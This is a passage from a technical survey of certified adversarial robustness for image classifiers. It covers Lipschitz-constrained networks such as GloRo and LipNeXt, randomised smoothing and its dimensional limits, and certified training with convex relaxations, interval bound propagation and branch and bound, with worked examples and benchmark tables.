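| Loss from using a global instead of a local constant | 1.13× | 1.02× |
| Remaining gap to DeepFool's distance | 1.82× | 1.15× |
| Median certified radius (ℓ2) | 0.012 | 1.02 |

The split is approximate because the true constants were estimated from the largest gradients found. But multiplying the layer constants accounts for most of the gap in the ordinary network, and using a local constant would have closed little of it. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was larger than 0.97, the median distance at which DeepFool had fooled the ordinary network.

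The method was weaker on deep networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Its median certified radius was only 0.029, with a clean accuracy of 96.4%. A modified network with a stricter target had a median above 0.08, but its clean accuracy was 86%. Both medians are well below 36/255 (about 0.14).

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson build the same condition into the network's output in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their GloRo networks have an extra class whose score is the second-highest logit plus √2·L·ε. If the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.5 and L is 1, the extra class scores 1.7 at ε = 36/255. This is below the top logit, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 2.21, which is above the top logit, so the prediction isn't certified at that radius. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy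 loss to all the classes, including the extra one, so an uncertified prediction counts as an error.

A flaw in the code can invalidate the certificate even if the theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that radius than the program had left uncertified. Power iteration is also a risk because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large, so a final certificate needs a method that approaches the norm from above.

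### Layers that neither stretch nor shrink

Most recent networks of this kind limit each layer's constant to 1, so their product is also 1. Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm would achieve this, but the bound could still be loose. In the example with alternating stretches, dividing both matrices by 2 makes each layer's constant 1, but the two layers together shrink every change to a quarter of its length. The logit margins shrink as well, so the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be.

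Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because all their singular values equal 1, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a stack of such layers the product bound and the true constant are both exactly 1 at any depth. The activation functions also matter, because a ReLU erases any change in a negative value. Many designs instead use the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts pairs of values, because neither shrinks a small change.

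An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they act:

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks add a penalty that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly guarantee the constant.
- **In the layer.** The network learns an unrestricted matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is a rotation by the difference between two entries of θ. The formula adds computation to every training step.
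- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so W stays orthogonal throughout.

Attention, the central operation in transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

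### LipNeXt

The largest networks of this type are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Earlier designs mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters, partly because the formulas that keep their layers orthogonal take a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates its orthogonal matrices directly in the optimiser. The exact update needs a matrix exponential, but large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of its power series are accurate enough. At the end of each epoch, the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

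LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

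The following table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with two earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, AOL and BRONet. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
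| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size, LipNeXt is slightly better than BRONet at every radius. Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images but worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Synthetic images raise all of BRONet's figures by at least five points, more than switching to LipNeXt at the same size does.

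On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii, without synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86M | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 86M | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
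| LiResNet | 51M | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, but the comparison network has about a fortieth as many parameters. At 36/255, LipNeXt gains 3.6 points over BRONet without synthetic images and only half a point with them, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. LipNeXt also trains in a low-precision number format, which makes it fast, but Brau and colleagues caution that its constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process, not just the final certification step.

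### Does the constraint cost expressive power?

Setting the Lipschitz constant L to 1 limits how quickly a network's output can change, but does not by itself rule out complicated boundaries between classes. If a network has a larger finite constant, dividing all its logits by that constant gives a function with constant 1 that makes the same predictions with the same certified radii.

Requiring every layer to have Lipschitz constant 1 is stricter than requiring it only of the whole function. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues showed that plain ReLU networks under this constraint can't even represent the absolute value function without losing slope. Networks that sort their values instead of applying ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, and Murari and colleagues later proved the same for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its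 output. But these results cover functions with a single output, and nobody knows whether they extend to the several outputs that a classifier with more than two classes needs. The result for sorting networks also concerns the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2.

In practice L still matters a great deal, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the absolute size of the logits. Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L. The second column gives the logit margin the formula requires at 36/255.

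| L | Margin needed | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

The two-class loss helps explain the pattern. At L = 1, an image that just reaches the required margin of 0.2 still has a loss of 0.60, so training keeps widening the margins of images that are already certified, at the expense of images that are harder to classify. At L = 128, the loss is close to zero long before the margin reaches the required 25.6, which leaves almost no gradient to widen it further. AutoAttack failed on 32.76% of the images even at the much larger radius of 0.5, so the certificate at L = 128 probably misses many images on which the network is robust.

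Chiron and colleagues' method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), chooses the Lipschitz limit L automatically by calibrating the network, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. After each epoch, LiST computes the factor T such that dividing the logits by T would calibrate the network on held-out images. It then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so the limit tightens. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

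That value favours clean accuracy over provable robustness. The LiST network had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5% at 36/255, and a separate experiment that ended at the same L had a certified accuracy of only 25.8%. Subtracting an offset of 3 from the correct logit during training, much as Lipschitz-margin training does, raised certified accuracy to 63.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%. The resulting network also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the Lipschitz networks in the main comparison, at 53.0%. A ResNet-18 trained against PGD had higher clean accuracy (87.0%) and AutoAttack accuracy (61.9%), but it has no certificate.

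So the constraint lowers accuracy at this scale, but much of the loss may come from limited network size and data. With 512 million parameters and synthetic training images, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 93.0% that Chiron and colleagues report for an ordinary ResNet-18, a far smaller network trained without extra images. Hu and colleagues also trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes. Making it four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

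## Can added noise supply the guarantee?

LipNeXt and the other Lipschitz networks get their certificates from constraints on every layer. Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how it makes a prediction. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs any classifier f (the base classifier) on each copy, and outputs the class that f returns most often. The noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved that this procedure resists small ℓ2 changes to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the probabilities with which f returns each class under noise.

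### From votes to a radius

Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

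The formula holds because moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier would lose votes fastest. With two classes, A and B, and the numbers above, the argument is as follows:

1. An attacker moves the input by a distance d. Of all the base classifiers that return A on 99% of the original cloud, the one that returns A least often on the new cloud is linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's direction.
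2. Since 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations, this boundary is 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the original input.
3. After the move, A's share of the votes is Φ(2.33 − d/σ). This is 91% at d = 0.5, 63% at d = 1 and 50% at d = 1.16.

Every other base classifier keeps at least as many votes for A, so A keeps its majority at any distance below 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from the voting probabilities of f alone. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), smoothing certifies the exact distance to the boundary, 0.2, for any σ. For a deep network, the true distance may be larger than R.

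*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz property. However erratic f is, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Over a distance d, the leading class's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most d/σ each, so the gap closes by at most 2d/σ. The smoothing radius is therefore also a margin divided by a rate of change, but averaging over noise limits that rate, so the layers need no constraint. The base classifier can be a transformer, for which Lipschitz certificates are still weak.

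### A guarantee with a stated probability

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many give the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for pA from this count, with a probability of at most 0.001 that the limit is too high.
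4. If the limit is above 1/2, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The last step assumes the worst case, in which all votes not cast for the candidate go to a single rival. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.145 instead of 1.163.

For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This error comes only from unlucky noise samples and does not depend on the choice of attack.

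The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that uses exact class probabilities, but a deployed one has to estimate them by voting on a limited number of noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and the probability that it outputs a different class from the ideal classifier is at most 0.001. An attacker just inside the certified radius can still bring the vote close to a tie and force the procedure to abstain. Even without an attack, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

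### Sampling cost and the cap on the radius

A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network. Smoothing typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input, according to *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025). Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies and a ResNet-50. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images this way. Prediction without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

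The number of copies, n, also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower confidence limit for pA is only α^(1/n), where α is the failure probability. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Using 10,000 copies reduces the cap to 3.2σ, and a million copies raise it only to about 4.35σ.

Certifying a large radius therefore requires a large σ, but more noise hides more of the image. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but the largest radius it could certify was below 1. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing σ separately for different inputs, although its proof requires σ to be constant throughout each certified region.

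Other researchers try to get more from each sample. Bounding each class's probability separately usually requires a correction that divides the failure probability among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which widens the confidence intervals. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) groups the classes so that the correction typically counts only three to five, without any extra passes through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, though a sound certificate must also account for the approximation error. *RRISE* trains a second model to estimate the radius, so a new image no longer needs thousands of passes.

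### What training contributes

The theorem holds regardless of how f is trained. A poorly trained network gives small radii or abstentions, but no more false certificates than a well-trained one. Training affects only how large the radii are and how often the prediction is correct.

An ordinary classifier does badly because it was not trained on such noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists CIFAR-10 results for smoothing with uniform noise, which suits ℓ1 changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10.2% after ordinary training, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Training on noisy images raised it to 69.8%. Cohen and colleagues also train on noisy images, using Gaussian noise at the same level as in certification.

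Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv adds adversarial training in which the attack targets the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. PGD searches an ℓ2 ball around each image for a change that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies. The network then trains on noisy versions of the changed image. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

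Salman and colleagues stress that this training is a heuristic with no guarantee of its own. A weak attack during training can leave pA lower than a stronger attack would have, but it can't invalidate the certificate. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of their networks was higher than the empirical robust accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and empirical accuracy is an upper bound, so a stronger attack couldn't reverse the ranking.

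*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains without an attack and puts the certified radius into the loss, much as Lipschitz-margin training does. The loss penalises each correctly classified image in proportion to how far its radius falls short of a target. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so training replaces them with the average of the network's class probabilities. On ImageNet, MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

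In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) do no new training. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. For each noisy copy, they find the point in the diffusion process where the noise level matches σ, remove the noise in a single step, and pass the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem applies unchanged, and a poor denoiser only makes the certified radius smaller.

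A single denoising step also gave better accuracy than the usual long sequence of steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the extra steps destroy information by adding new noise, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) finds that they add variance.

The table shows ImageNet results that Carlini and colleagues compiled, using the best of three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1) at each radius. Clean accuracy is for the network used at radius 0.5.

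| Method | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 67% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 65% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| MACER | 68% | 57% | 31% | 14% |
| Diffusion denoising | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Denoising brings a large gain at the smallest radius and none at the largest, where σ has to be high and the denoiser has to infer more of the image. Part of the gain also comes from a much larger classifier and extra training data, which the other three methods didn't use.

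### Recent results on ImageNet

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest ImageNet figures for smoothing. The researchers observe that a diffusion model misestimates some of the noise, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They therefore fine-tune the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise to raise the classifier's loss. The table compares this with their own runs of Carlini and colleagues' method, with and without fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise.

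| ℓ2 radius | σ | No fine-tuning | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 1 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Clean accuracy in the last column was 79% at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies, each passed through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million.

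These figures come from 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images with a larger classifier. At radius 1.5, the increase from their published 38.1% to 56% is too large for the small sample to explain. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with a single pass and no failure probability, but unlike these systems, it doesn't start from a large pretrained network.

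In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed by training one network to classify noisy images directly. During pretraining, the network learns similar internal representations for versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, they report ImageNet certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than with Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, using about 85 times less computation for inference. Certifying one ImageNet image with DensePure, which runs many denoising steps on each copy, took them 52 minutes.

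### Why the ℓ∞ radius is small

A certificate for ℓ2 changes also covers some ℓ∞ changes. If an image has d pixel values, the ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at this limit, more than any earlier method in their comparison.

The conversion is much less useful at larger limits and resolutions. At 8/255, the usual limit in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius has to be 1.74, and Salman and colleagues' basic method certified only 24% of images at 1.75. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so 8/255 needs a radius of about 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1.

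Other noise distributions don't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for a broad class of distributions when the noise is drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. The largest certifiable ℓp radius falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as converting a Gaussian certificate. Uniform noise within an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball does worse.

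In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) derive a lower bound on the noise needed for the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier, even if the noise is correlated between pixels. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε and a fixed gap between the top two class scores, the noise variance in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to dε², where d is the number of pixels. They conclude that on high-dimensional images the noise eventually overwhelms the content.

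For ℓ2 changes, the limit on the certified radius under Gaussian noise barely depends on the dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result by Wu and colleagues for continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. The certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. Gaussian noise has a typical length of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of roughly 5σ.

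Cohen and colleagues also point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Suppose an image becomes four times wider and taller without gaining detail. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels recovers the smaller image and divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ can be four times larger at the same accuracy. The ℓ2 radius then quadruples, but so does √d, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The accuracy lost to the dimension limit in practice therefore depends on whether the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

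The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the voting probabilities. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states this assumption and describes an algorithm that avoids it by measuring more properties of the base classifier, but that algorithm is about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, points to double-sampling randomised smoothing as another possible way round the limits. However, smoothing works with any network because it uses only the voting probabilities, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

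## How does training on worst-case bounds produce networks that can be verified?

Randomised smoothing uses only the base classifier's votes, which limits the ℓ∞ radius it can certify on large images. Verifiers that use the network's weights don't have this limit, but the lower bound they compute on an ordinary network's logit margin is usually far too low to prove robustness. Certified training therefore computes this bound at every training step and adjusts the weights to raise it.

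### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a two-class network has two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and the following logit margin:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = h1 − h2 − 0.2

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.2 can set x1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest margin in this ball is 0.2, which occurs when x2 = 0.2, so the network is robust at this input. Verification methods differ in how much of this 0.2 margin they can prove.

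### The convex outer bound

The second ReLU makes the problem hard because its input, x1 − x2, ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. It is called unstable because it is active for some points in the ball and outputs zero for others. The first ReLU is stable because x1 + x2 is always positive.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each unstable ReLU with a triangle. If its input z lies between l and u, its output h can be any value that satisfies

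h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every true output and some impossible ones. For h2 the upper edge is 0.75z + 0.15, so at z = 0.2 the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.3, although the true output is 0.2. All the constraints are now linear, so a linear program can find the lowest margin. If that margin is positive even with the impossible outputs included, the network is robust.

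Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would take too long. But every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem whose allowed solutions each give a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that they could compute one good dual solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. For the small network, the pass works as follows:

1. Start with the margin's coefficients on h1 and h2, which are 1 and −1.
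2. Go back through the ReLUs. The coefficient of h1 stays the same because h1 is stable. The coefficient of h2 is multiplied by the slope 0.75, and the offset 0.15 is subtracted from the bound.
3. Go back through the weights. The coefficient of x1 is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and that of x2 is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

The margin is therefore at least 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.35 everywhere in the ball. This lower bound is linear, so its minimum over the ball is its value at the original input minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its coefficients, which is 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. This is below the margin's true minimum of 0.2, but it is positive, which is enough to prove robustness.

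The calculation requires l and u for every hidden unit, and Wong and Kolter obtain them by running the same procedure on each layer in turn. This step takes the most computation because it requires a pass for every input dimension and another for every unstable ReLU. For training, they put the margin bounds into the cross-entropy loss, which gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can lower that limit directly.

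On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trained network had 98.2% clean accuracy, 95.9% accuracy under PGD and 94.2% certified accuracy. The best earlier guarantee was 65%. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture had 98.9% clean accuracy, but the method certified none of its images, even though PGD failed on 18% of them. Certified training took five hours on one GPU, which Wong and Kolter say is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

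### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is much cheaper. It stores only a lower and an upper limit for each unit and ignores how the units depend on one another. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's intervals by a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them to

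μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because the worst case for each unit moves every input in whichever direction hurts most. A ReLU is then applied to the lower and upper limits separately.

In the small network, the centre (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1.0, 0.2) and the radius (0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 0.4). After the ReLUs, h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h2 between 0 and 0.6. IBP's lower bound on the margin is then 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2, so IBP fails to prove that the prediction is robust, although it is.

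The two extremes can't occur at the same input. Unit h1 falls to 0.6 only at (0.4, 0.2), where h2 is 0.2, and h2 rises to 0.6 only at (0.8, 0.2), where h1 is 1. IBP doesn't track that both units depend on x1, so it combines the worst value of each.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Resulting loss | Proves robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.60 | – |
| Convex outer bound | 0.1 | 0.64 | Yes |
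| IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 | No |

With more than two classes, the IBP loss is the cross-entropy of a worst-case set of logits, in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class has its upper limit. Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds by bounding the differences between logits directly. For example, if the correct class has logit h + 0.5 and another class has logit h, with h between 0 and 1, bounding each logit separately gives a worst-case margin of −0.5. But h cancels in the difference, so the margin is always 0.5.

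The bounds are extremely loose at the start of training, and Gowal and colleagues found that training on them directly was unstable. They therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to its target. The loss is a weighted average of the clean loss and the IBP loss, shifting gradually from the clean loss alone to an equal split.

IBP adds only about two forward passes to each training step. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

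Although the bounds were looser, the results were mostly better. Certified accuracy rose from a previous best of 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and Kolter's approach remained ahead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and certified 6.1% of images at 1/255, which is low but above the 0.1% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

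### How the network adapts to the bound

IBP training works because many networks can make similar predictions, and intervals are much tighter on some of them than on others. For example, a network with the margin 2·ReLU(x2) − 0.2 has the same clean margin as the small network at (0.6, 0.4) and the same true minimum over the ball. Because it uses x2 only once, IBP loses no precision by ignoring dependencies. The resulting interval for the margin runs from 0.2 to 1, which is entirely positive and so proves the network robust. The IBP loss is lower for this network than for the original, so training on that loss favours it.

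Gowal and colleagues measured the effect by certifying their trained networks twice, once with interval bound propagation (IBP) alone and once with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image.

| Task | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

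At the larger radii, interval bounds certify almost every image that the solver does. At 2/255, a network's certified accuracy is six percentage points lower with interval bounds than with the solver, so it depends on the verifier as well as the training method.

Networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) adapt specifically to interval bounds. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. IBP certified 89.3% of the test images, while CROWN, a linear relaxation that is usually much tighter, certified 34.7%, and Wong and Kolter's method certified 2.2%. Part of the reason is that both relaxations bound some unstable ReLUs from below with a single sloping line that goes below zero. A ReLU's output is never negative, and the interval's lower bound stops at zero.

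### Branch and bound

An exact solver can prove what IBP misses by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network only h2 is unstable, so there are two:

- **h2 is active.** It equals x1 − x2, so x1 cancels and the margin is 2·x2 − 0.2. The lowest value is 0.2.
- **h2 outputs zero.** The margin is h1 − 0.2, and h1 is at least 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.4.

Every input in the ball falls into one of the cases, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere. The split helps only because the first case treats h2 as a linear function of the inputs. With plain intervals, the upper bound on h2 would still be 0.6, and the lower bound on the margin would again be −0.2.

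Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It first computes a lower bound on the margin that is quick to compute, and if the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and computes a new bound for each. It splits further only the cases whose bound is still negative, and it stops if it finds an input that the network misclassifies. With enough time the method always reaches an answer, but n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases.

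Good bounds and good choices of which ReLU to split reduce the number of cases to check, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard cases often still cannot be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Researchers count an image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so a published certified accuracy may be lower than an unlimited search would give.

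### Why other networks are hard to verify

Ordinary training doesn't penalise wide intervals, and intervals widen quickly with depth. Suppose a unit adds 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the inputs all have intervals of the same width, the unit's interval is ten times as wide as each of theirs. Four such layers would make an interval 10,000 times as wide if no ReLU cut it off. Wide intervals leave many ReLUs unstable, which loosens the linear relaxations too and gives branch and bound more cases to check.

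An ordinary network can't be certified at most images partly because it isn't robust there. Adversarially trained networks show the difficulty of verification more clearly. Gowal and colleagues trained a network against PGD on MNIST that kept 98.7% accuracy under a strong PGD attack at ε = 0.1, slightly more than their IBP network, but they couldn't verify it beyond trivial bounds within the time limit. The network may be robust at nearly all of the images it classified correctly under attack, but nobody has proved it.

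Adversarial training makes networks a little easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that a network's IBP loss was lower when the training attack took more steps, because multi-step attacks make the network closer to linear within the ball. But PGD evaluates the network only at the inputs it visits, so training against it does not directly constrain the intervals in between. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports that certified accuracy after adversarial training usually remains low whichever relaxation the verifier uses.

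### CROWN-IBP

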